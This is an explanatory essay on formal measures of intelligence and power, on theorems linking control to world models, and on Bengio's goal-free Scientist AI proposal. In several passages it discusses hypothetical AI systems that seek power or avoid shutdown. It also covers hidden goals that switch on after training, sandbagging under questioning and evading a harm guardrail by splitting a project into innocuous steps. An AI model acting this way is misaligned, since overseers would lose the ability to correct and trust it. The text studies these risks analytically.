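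A second comment imagines a brilliant AI that has sensors and electricity but no means of acting on the world. It would score no better than chance, however much it understood. On the cognitive view, that score clearly understates its intelligence. Yudkowsky's main concern, though, was harm, and he argued in *Optimization* that the concept of a powerful optimization process is enough to discuss an AI that could damage humanity on a global scale. For that purpose, optimization power is more useful before it is divided by resources, because people harmed by a system have little reason to care whether it succeeded through cleverness or money.

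### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Optimization power describes results in a particular setting. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure how well an agent does in general, so *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments into a formula.

They represent the agent as a policy, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment is anything computable that responds to those actions with new observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, a good agent notices the bias and switches to guessing two, which is right 81% of the time, while guessing one is right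 only 18% of the time.

The agent learns what the goal is from the reward, as a dog learns a trick from treats. Legg and Hutter allowed that something without an objective could perhaps be intelligent, but argued that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This gives a reason to include goals in a test of intelligence, but they still concede to the cognitive view that intelligence might exist without goals. The goals in the formula come from the environment, so the formula fits only the weaker version of the agency view.

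The formula itself is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy π in the environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and compare a specialist that is perfect in the simplest one with a generalist that does fairly well in all three.

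| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.500 | 0.525 |

The generalist wins narrowly. If it earned 0.55 in each environment, its total would fall to 0.48 and the specialist would win. A specialist in the most complex environment would score only 0.125. Breadth therefore counts, but success in simple environments counts far more than success in complex ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes this criticism of the full formula. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Running a hospital surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so doing it well would barely affect the score.

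The environments can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would not add up to a finite number. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. There is good reason for doubt, because the razor is advice for someone who doesn't know which environment they are in, whereas an examiner chooses the test environments and could weight them by how common or important they are.

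### Whether a billion dollars would raise the score

*“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, an online post, applies the Bill Gates example to Legg and Hutter's definition, this time with a gift of a billion dollars. A commenter replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, not about the agent. Legg and Hutter's sum already scores every policy across all environments, including those where the agent starts rich and those where it starts poor. Receiving a gift of money or winning an election moves a person from one environment to another but doesn't change their policy, so their score stays the same.

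The post's author accepted that this works for the formula but noted that the one-sentence definition doesn't include it. The author also asked about charisma and physical strength, which seem to belong to a person as much as reasoning does. The commenter agreed that a policy could be charismatic, since it can contain social skills, but argued that an algorithm can't be strong, because the muscles have to be part of the environment. This distinction is clear for software that can run on many machines, but less clear for people, whose reasoning and muscles are parts of one body.

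The formula also works well for the village idiot who has learned a password. His policy now starts by typing it, which helps only in environments where that password opens an account. Any program that simulates such an environment has to contain the password, so a 40-bit password reduces the environment's weight by a factor of roughly a trillion. Learning the password therefore greatly increases his optimization power but barely raises his Legg-Hutter score.

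Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, claim that the Legg-Hutter definition "measures what matters for control". They argue that if two agents with conflicting goals and very different scores share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. But a conflict happens in one environment and from one starting position. The score leaves out starting resources, so it can't predict the winner when one side starts with the money and the army. A specialist may also beat a higher-scoring generalist at the task it specializes in. Their claim is plausible if the two sides start with similar resources, or if the gap in ability is large enough to outweigh everything else. The second condition might hold for a very advanced AI, but that needs evidence the definition can't provide.

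### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take a page in another. An environment's complexity, and therefore its weight, depends on which reference machine the examiner picks. In the example with three environments, a machine that reversed the weights would raise the third specialist's score from 0.125 to 0.5 with no change in the specialist's behaviour.

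Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine matters far more for action than for prediction. Changing the machine causes an ideal predictor to make at most a fixed number of extra mistakes, because the predictor keeps seeing what happens and corrects itself. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never find out that it was wrong about the others.

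Their proof concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score if the examiner uses the same weights as it does. Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy, such as sitting still, and construct a reference machine that gives a weight of one half to a special environment. While the agent sits still, this environment behaves exactly like the original mixture of environments. If the agent does anything else, its reward is zero forever. The original mixture keeps a weight of only ε/2, where ε is a small number.

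If ε is 0.01, AIXI's prior makes it a hundred times more likely that moving will bring zero reward forever than that the original mixture is right. The value of moving under the original mixture is at most 1, so its overall expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore sits still as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01. It never learns that moving is harmless, because an agent that sits still gets the same observations under both possibilities. From this Leike and Hutter derive that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable machine, and that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the examiner's machine differs from its own.

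The machines in these proofs are contrived, and a defender could argue that any natural machine would rank a person above a thermostat. But when Leike and Hutter wrote, nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and they saw none in sight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a partial remedy, choosing symmetrical weights so that a policy that acts at random always scores one half. This fixes one point on the scale but doesn't settle how to rank the policies above it. Anyone who claims that a future AI system will be some number of times more intelligent than a person, in Legg and Hutter's sense, would first have to name the reference machine.

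### Empowerment

Other researchers set out to measure an agent's position instead of its skill. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that requires no goals at all. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's next few actions can carry to its own sensors:

empowerment of a state = maximum, over ways of choosing the next n actions, of the information that the resulting sensor reading gives about those actions

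If nothing is random, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. For example, suppose a robot on a five-by-five grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. From the centre it can reach five squares in one step, which gives log₂5, or 2.3 bits. From a corner it can reach only three, which gives 1.6 bits. In two steps it can reach thirteen squares from the centre and six from the corner, which gives 3.7 and 2.6 bits.

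Empowerment measures what an agent could bring about from where it is, whether or not it ever does. This makes it a measure of power, although the paper's subtitle calls it a measure of control. Money and political office raise an agent's empowerment whenever they add to the results it can choose between. Skill doesn't affect empowerment, because the formula uses the best way of choosing actions, however the agent actually chooses. If the same moves are available to both, a clever robot and a broken one that always turns left have the same empowerment in the same square.

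Empowerment weights every distinguishable outcome equally. Someone who can choose one of 1,024 wallpaper patterns has 10 bits of empowerment, while someone who can only permit or forbid a missile launch has one. A measure without goals can't reflect that the second choice matters more.

### POWER and the theorem about optimal policies

Turner and co-authors (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, brought goals back in by averaging over many of them. They write their measure, POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It represents how well a perfect agent could do from a given state, averaged over a range of possible goals:

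POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of (best achievable value from s − reward for being in s)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose a corridor leads to one room, and whoever enters the room stays there forever. A goal assigns the room a reward between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. The average reward is 1/2, so the POWER of standing in the corridor is 1/2. If the corridor leads to three such rooms, a perfect agent picks the best one for its goal. The best of three independent random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 3/4, so the POWER rises to 3/4, even though the average reward of each room is still 1/2.

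Suppose the agent is at a junction, with one room down the left corridor and three down the right, and is patient enough that distance doesn't affect its choice. If its goal rewards only the left room, the best policy is to go left. Moving that reward among the four rooms gives four possible goals, and three of them make it best to go right. The theorem generalises this argument. If the options in one direction include a relabelled copy of the options in the other, then for any assignment of rewards, at least half of its reshuffled versions make the direction with more options at least as good as the other. Switching a machine off usually leaves it with a single possible future, so in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to stay on.

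Turner and co-authors assume an environment with a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a policy that is optimal for its goal. Real systems usually see only part of their surroundings, and training doesn't make them optimal. "Most" in the theorem means most possible goals, but developers don't pick goals by shuffling rewards at random. If they successfully train a system to accept being switched off, its goal belongs to the minority. The theorem shows that such goals are a minority in these environments, but it doesn't show that training will fail to find one.

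Legg and Hutter's measure rates a policy across environments, while Turner and co-authors' measure, POWER, rates a state across goals, assuming the best policy for each goal. A president who loses an election therefore keeps the same Legg-Hutter score but loses POWER. A fool and a brilliant strategist in the same office, with the same actions open to them, have equal POWER, because their actual skill isn't part of the calculation. A penniless person's POWER may be surprisingly high if γ is close to 1, because the calculation assumes the best possible use of their opportunities and barely discounts the rewards they could get after becoming rich.

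### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), argued that neither skill nor success is a good guide to intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. His full formula uses the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter's does, but its basic form is roughly:

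intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more the test situations differ from those the learner practised on. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game, and the test hands are equally unfamiliar to both. Each started with 10 arbitrary units of relevant knowledge, but one needed 40 units of practice and the other needed 990. Adding knowledge and practice gives denominators of 50 and 1,000, so the first player scores twenty times as high although they now play equally well.

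Money could pay for more lessons, but the lessons would count as experience and increase the denominator. A high office wouldn't raise the score either, unless it came with a better way of learning. The examiner chooses the tasks, so the formula leaves out the learner's own goals and anything the learner could do outside the test.

This is close to what the cognitive view means by acquiring knowledge, but it leaves out how much knowledge a system ends up with. A program that learned chemistry slowly from every textbook could know as much as one that learned it quickly from a single shelf. The slow learner would score much lower, but its knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to make a poison.

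## Whether control requires a model, and whether prediction leads to agency

The formal measures score prediction and control separately, but a system may need one ability to have the other. If good control requires a world model, every capable agent contains knowledge that its overseers could try to extract. If good prediction requires agency, nobody can build a system that predicts well without pursuing goals.

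### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady by responding to disturbances, as an office building's heating and cooling system does.

Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome, which is its average unpredictability in bits. An outcome that never varies has an entropy of zero. Suppose each day is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot. A regulator that heats the building on cold days, cools it on hot days and does nothing on mild days keeps the rooms comfortable every day, so the entropy is zero. If the regulator instead has a 50% chance of heating on each mild day, the rooms are too warm one day in six on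 average and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

The general proof considers a regulator that sometimes gives one response to a state of the system and sometimes another. If the results differ, the regulator could lower their entropy by always giving one of the two responses. If the results are the same, the second response is an unnecessary complication. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to responses a model.

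That is less than the slogan implies. Richens and Everitt point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that the mapping can be trivial. If a sealed window keeps a room dry in all weather, a regulator that always keeps it sealed is as good as any, but its behavior carries no information about the weather. Even a mapping that distinguishes cold days from hot ones is only a list of responses, and doesn't include a forecast for tomorrow or the effect of heating the building on a hot day. Entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a controller that held the offices at 45 degrees all year would get a perfect score.

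### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt wanted a theorem that would justify the claim that control requires a model, so they asked what a decision-maker must know to keep choosing well after its environment changes.

A fall in a barometer's reading is usually followed by rain. Someone who knows only this correlation can use the barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella, but will wrongly expect rain if a child pushes the needle down by hand. To avoid that mistake, the person has to know that low air pressure moves the needle and that the needle has no effect on the weather.

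Richens and Everitt represent such knowledge as a causal model, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. They model a change in the environment as an intervention that sets or shifts one variable, or as a random mixture of several interventions. Their three main assumptions are that the agent learns which change has occurred but can't practise in the new conditions, that its best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that its decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine its payoff.

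They prove that, for almost all environments of this kind, the agent's best decisions under all such changes determine the causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable makes the payoff more erratic without changing its average. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, they still determine an approximate model, though it may lack some weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

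The proof works by giving the agent choices to make. Suppose an experimenter wants to find out how likely rain is to wet a lawn, and the agent has to bet on whether the lawn is wet. The prize is the same for either correct answer.

1. The experimenter tells the agent that a random device will make it rain with probability q, and will otherwise keep the lawn dry.
2. The experimenter starts with q at 1, where the agent bets on wet, and lowers q until the agent switches to dry.
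3. At the switching point both bets are equally good, so q multiplied by the unknown probability equals one half.

If the agent switches when q is 0.625, the unknown probability is 0.8. (If rain wets the lawn less than half the time, the device has to force the lawn wet instead of dry.) The algorithm uses many mixtures like this to fill in the rest of the diagram. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how the accuracy of the recovered model depended on the quality of the agent's decisions.

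One of their examples is a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. If she can judge risk well there without trial and error, she must have a good idea of how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem is seriously limited by its assumption that the agent's decisions don't affect its environment, just as the doctor's assessment doesn't change the patient's illness. Control means changing what happens next, so strictly the result is about judgement in changing conditions. Richens and Everitt adopted the assumption to simplify their proofs and expected that others could remove it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends the result to agents whose decisions affect the environment. The theorem also applies only to agents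 that cope with interventions on every variable, which no doctor does. An agent that copes with fewer changes would presumably reveal a less complete model.

### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with actions that do change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's results never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in.

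The agent takes a goal as input. The goal may be to reach a certain state, to complete a series of steps in order, or to complete either of two such series. The number of steps in the series is the goal's depth, n. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far the agent can fall short. If a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

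From the policy of any such agent, an observer can calculate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot's grip on a door handle works 70% of the time, and the observer doesn't know this. The observer asks the robot to achieve either of two goals. Both involve trying the handle ten times, returning to the same position before each try. The first goal requires the grip to work at most r times, and the second requires it to work more than r times. The two goals also require different actions at some stage, so the observer can tell from the robot's behaviour which one it is pursuing.

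| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | What a perfect agent pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The robot switches when r reaches 7, so the observer can infer that the grip works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred tries, the range would be about one percentage point wide. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, so the observer learns less. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the observer enough information to simulate the whole environment.

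The formula implies that the depth of the goals an agent can handle affects the precision of the extracted model more than the agent's failure rate does. The behaviour of an agent with a δ of 0.1 on goals of depth 101 determines the 70% figure to within about 7 percentage points. For a much worse agent, with a δ of 0.9, the margin is about 20 points at that depth, but it falls to about 2 points if the agent maintains the same δ on goals of depth 10,001. For a result that happens once in a thousand times, the first agent's error can be nearly five in a thousand, so its behaviour need not reveal whether the event is possible at all. The extracted model is therefore at its weakest when used to check for rare disasters.

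The theorem has an exception for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose a robot has to get through a door on its next move, and one door opens 60% of the time and the other 30%. The robot needs to know only that the first door is better. It would make the same choice if the figures were 99% and 1%, so neither number can be worked out from its choice. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on one-step goals puts no useful limit on any of the probabilities.

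They tested the method on a random simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer series of goals. This suggests the result doesn't require an agent to be equally competent at every goal, at least in an environment small enough to fit in a table.

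The theorem shows that an outside observer can compute the probabilities from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses them to plan or could itself make a forecast. An enormous printed table listing the right action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions, although a table doesn't predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove that a world model exists, not that the agent uses it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that even an action policy can count as containing an implicit model. If a world model must be information that the system itself can use to predict, the theorem doesn't prove that a compact machine has one, but it makes one likely, because a table of that size wouldn't fit in any real computer.

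Together, the two theorems imply that pursuing new goals in a familiar environment takes less knowledge than coping with a new environment. Suppose two gauges in a factory always move together. To plan its actions, an agent only needs to know the probability of each pair of readings after each action. It needs to know which gauge affects the other only if someone adjusts one of them by hand. An AI system could therefore pursue many different goals in the conditions it was trained for and still misjudge what happens when those conditions change.

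Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. Their method needs only the agent's responses to goals, so it would work on a system whose internal workings are secret. It would be hard to apply in the real world, where the number of states is astronomical and the agent sees only some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the theorem to agents with incomplete information, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents theorems of its own on decisions under uncertainty. Neither paper would help with an agent that deliberately performed badly when questioned, since the method infers the world model's probabilities from the agent's attempts to succeed.

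### Why a thermostat needs no model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A machine can keep checking its surroundings instead of storing a description of them. A thermostat, for example, corrects for an open window, a room full of guests or a sudden frost without storing information about any of them, because each one changes the temperature it measures.

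Neither of the newer theorems applies to a thermostat. It has one goal and can't be given another, it never has to do several things in order, and it isn't told when conditions change. The 2024 theorem also excludes it because the heater changes the temperature the thermostat controls. The good regulator theorem fits better, since a thermostat has one response to each temperature, but calling that a model adds nothing to the description.

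Even so, the thermostat's rule relies on the fact that the heater warms the room. A thermostat wired to the air conditioner by mistake would keep cooling a cold room until somebody intervened. To work with either wiring, a device would need information about what its switch does. If it also had to dry laundry by a set time, it would need information about how long damp clothes take to dry. So Brooks was right about controlling a single variable under constant observation, but the theorems of Richens and his co-authors count against his view for agents that must reach many distant goals.

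### Bengio's plan for a predictor without goals

All these results start from a competent agent and derive a model. They don't show that anything with a good model is an agent. But Richens and Everitt proved that someone who has the causal model can calculate good decisions for any stated payoff in that environment. A model therefore supplies much of what an agent needs, but somebody still has to state the payoff, do the calculation and act on the answer.

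Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, access and goal-directedness to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Driving software has goals and access to a car, but it knows only about driving. An agent with broad knowledge and no way to act would be like a person with locked-in syndrome. Removing any one of the three properties, they say, would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to have no goals and very little access, so that the limited access still helps if the system turns out to have goals.

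They define a goal as a preference that the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose 20% of scans with a certain appearance show a tumour. A program trained with the logarithmic score will report 20%. If its developers make tumours count double in training, it does best by reporting 33%. The extra 13 points come from the developers' choice rather than the evidence, so on this definition the second program is slightly goal-directed. The definition is broad, since it covers a program that doesn't plan anything, but it gives engineers a clear target, a system whose answers depend only on evidence.

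Scientist AI would have two parts. The first, a world model, generates causal theories to explain the available data. A theory gets more weight if it makes the data likely, and its initial weight halves with each extra bit needed to state it. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. It averages over the theories instead of using only the best one.

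For example, suppose the system gives 70% weight to a theory on which a new drug harms 1% of patients, and 30% to a theory on which it harms 40%. The inference machine calculates a 12.7% chance of harm. A system that used only the leading theory would estimate 1%, and a hospital might approve the drug.

A language model learns what people are likely to write, whether or not it is true. Scientist AI would treat an advertisement for a baldness cure as evidence that somebody claimed the cure works. It would separately estimate the probability that the claim is true, based partly on why the advertiser might have made it.

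### Safeguards against hidden goals

Bengio and colleagues accept that a system might develop goals even if nobody meant it to have any. Their first protection is a training objective under which each question has only one optimal answer, the correct probability. A perfect predictor always gives that answer, so it can't choose among answers according to their effects on the world.

This protection has two gaps. The first is that a question may rest on an impossible premise, such as what unemployment would be if the government both raised a tax and left it alone. The probability is then zero divided by zero, so any answer fits. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system reject questions whose premises are impossible or nearly so. The second gap is that a real network only approximates the optimum. They expect more computing power to shrink the errors, which is reasonable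 if the errors are accidental. But if training had produced a hidden goal, the remaining errors could all favour it, and a small average error wouldn't reveal the pattern.

Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden goals are improbable. A theory of the world that also contained instructions for an agent would take longer to state, and ten extra bits reduce its initial weight by a factor of 1,024. Pursuing a hidden goal would also use computing power that the system needs for its predictions, making them less accurate. But a theory that makes honest predictions throughout training, and departs from them only when some later condition is met, would still start with a lower weight but might lose very little accuracy. How much lower depends on how many bits a goal takes, which nobody knows. Bengio and colleagues themselves call for more research on this threat.

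The system would also keep no state between questions, and the same question would always get the same probability. An agent with a plan that takes weeks needs a record of its progress, which this design doesn't keep. But if a question describes the AI system and its recent history, a hidden agent could work out its situation from that. Bengio and colleagues would therefore avoid mentioning the system in the questions they put to it where possible, and otherwise ask it to assume that it has no influence on the world.

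### Whether prediction needs experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superhuman predictor would have to steer, because it would have to plan experiments and choose its own thoughts. Their example, in the supplement on the If Anyone Builds It site, is a researcher who discovers halfway through building an apparatus that it needs stronger magnets, and so has to change the plan.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can propose theories and estimate which experiment would best distinguish them, while people decide whether to carry it out. An experiment's rating can be calculated from probabilities. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one predicts a positive result 90% of the time while the other predicts it 10% of the time. The experiment would provide, on average, 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. If both theories predicted a positive result half the time,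 it would provide none. A separate network could learn to propose highly rated experiments using results simulated by the world model, without running any real experiments.

A network that looks for informative experiments has a target, and Bengio and colleagues recognize that it might propose tampering with the source of the information. They would exclude such proposals and have another copy of the system check for harmful ones. If people also buy the equipment and can refuse to run the experiment, they have a chance to stop a harmful proposal before it does any damage.

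The best-known success of this division of labour is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Its predictions depended on experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but people planned and performed them. But AlphaFold covers one narrow field in which the data already existed. A system asked to predict the behaviour of something nobody had studied would have to wait for people to study it.

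The point about choosing one's thoughts is harder to answer by dividing the work, because Scientist AI would also choose its thoughts. Bengio and colleagues want it to spend time on difficult questions generating arguments that reduce its uncertainty, so they agree that good prediction involves directing one's own computation. The two sides disagree about whether a system that directs its reasoning towards accurate answers would also start to direct the outside world. A program that factorises large numbers chooses which divisors to try next, but it searches only over numbers, so acquiring another computer is never among its options. A general reasoner could consider that option, and might correctly conclude that another computer would improve its answers.

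Whether the predictor would act on this conclusion depends on what training has encouraged. Bengio and colleagues say they would worry about a system trained to maximise its accuracy over the long run, because making the world more predictable would then be a good strategy. They propose training on a fixed set of data, where the only way to improve the score is to change the network's internal numbers. This removes a direct incentive to act on the world, which is an advantage over training by reward, but it doesn't prove that the finished network has no goals. The magnet example doesn't prove that the network would have goals either, because somebody has to steer the experiment but it need not be the predictor.

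### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect what it forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month. If a trusted system announces 2%, depositors stay calm and the figure remains correct. If it announces 100%, they all withdraw their money and the bank certainly fails. Both forecasts are accurate, so requiring a single optimal answer doesn't determine which one the system announces. The second gets a better logarithmic score, a perfect 0 against an average of −0.14 for the first. A system trained on the results of its published forecasts could therefore learn to cause bank failures, even if no one gave it a goal involving banks.

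Bengio and colleagues would ask the system how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the answer. That question has one correct answer, 2%. A second copy of the system could then estimate what would happen if the authorities published the figure, and warn them if publishing it would do harm.

The remedy works well for the bank, but an election campaign or a central bank often wants to know what will happen when people do see the forecasts, and the hypothetical answer may be far from that. The hypothetical question may also become harder to ask sensibly. Once millions of people consult such a system every day, and the data it learns from are full of their reactions, a world just like ours except that the system has no influence becomes very improbable. The safeguards are supposed to reject questions with improbable premises.

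### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user can supply the properties that a predictor lacks. The user asks the predictor what a skilled agent would do next to achieve a goal, has a simple program carry out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. The predictor still has no goal or memory, but the combination has both, plus whatever access the program has. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves and say it could happen by accident or on purpose. The loop would work because, by the theorem, a causal model is enough to find good decisions.

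So the safety of Scientist AI would depend on the whole installation, not just the predictor. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, a copy of the system that estimates the probability that an answer or action will cause harm and blocks it if that probability is too high. With a limit of 5%, it would block the drug with the 12.7% chance of harm. A user might get around the guardrail by dividing a dangerous project into steps that look harmless separately, and a thief who copied the system could remove it. Bengio and colleagues agree that technical measures aren't enough and that laws and treaties would have to address the remaining risks.

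Many users would have ordinary reasons to build the loop. Writers on AI risk distinguish a tool AI, which answers questions and leaves the action to people, from an agent AI, which acts. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools, which puts pressure on the people who build and buy tools to turn them into agents. One of his reasons is that people are slow, so a firm that lets its AI act immediately will beat a firm that waits for an employee to approve each suggestion. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to perform and how to improve its own design.

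The argument from speed is strong in share trading, where an opportunity may last a fraction of a second. It is weaker for a new medicine, which has to go through lengthy trials whoever designed it. The argument from learning partly repeats the one about experiments and has a similar answer. A system can select data solely for how informative they are, with no further goal. But if people have to approve each selection, the tool again learns more slowly than the agent.

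Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for AI systems that are more agentic and autonomous, and they write that the only solution is global coordination. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on restrictions if a safer kind of AI already provides many of the benefits. If governments don't agree, they would use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other people's agents. For this to work, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Gwern is right that agents learn faster, that condition will get harder to meet over time.

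### What researchers have built

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit based in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. The short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model to briefly explain what might go wrong with a proposed action and estimate the risk. The long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch on the two-part design.

A successful short-term guardrail would be useful, but it would provide little evidence about whether a very capable predictor can work without goals. The guardrail would start from a model that learned to imitate people, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such a model may have absorbed human-like agency along with human knowledge. Only the long-term system would test their main claim.

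When they published the plan, the training methods they favour had produced only theories that covered particular fields and were short enough for a network much smaller than those of the leading AI systems. They said no one had yet shown how the methods would scale up. The experiments on the other half of the question were also small, with 20 states in one case and two hidden variables in the other. None of this work tests a predictor with knowledge as broad as a leading AI agent's.

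A direct test of whether prediction leads to agency would need a predictor trained without imitating humans or receiving reward. Researchers could ask it each question twice, telling it once that they will delete the answer unread and once that a government will act on it. Its probabilities should differ only as far as the government's action would change the outcome. If they differed by more, and always in a direction that gave the system more computing power or less supervision, that would be evidence of a goal.

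## Two senses of intelligence in the argument for existential risk

A well-known argument that highly intelligent machines could cause human extinction fails if the word "intelligent" changes its meaning between the steps. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that it does change. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
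2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is a short form of the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012. Bostrom's claim is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. A highly intelligent machine could therefore want nothing except paperclips. There may be a few exceptions, such as the goal of becoming stupid.

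Müller and Cannon think the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both true, but only if they use "intelligence" in different senses. The singularity claim needs general intelligence. Bostrom describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field of interest, and people can ask whether their goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. An argument that switches between these senses is invalid, because its premises are about different things and don't together support the conclusion.

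General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon argue that this does not solve the problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a superintelligent mind, and the mind would also have a part that reflects on goals.

### Attempts to use a single sense

Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. Müller and Cannon argue that a person brought up to count grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up. A defender of the argument would have to claim that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the result. Müller and Cannon reject all four claims because people sometimes do reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. But the human example shows only that a general intelligence can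 revise its goals. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it requires only that some highly intelligent minds would keep a bad goal.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, is superhuman at reaching its goal but harmless. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would improve its results. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer becomes dangerous only by considering the world outside the game, which they call widening the frame and regard as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why a machine that can consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent would not also consider whether some things matter more than winning.

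They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The example undermines their argument, because the general reconsiders which battles to fight in order to win the war but never asks whether her side deserves to win. This broader thinking requires wide knowledge and flexible planning, and both can serve a fixed goal.

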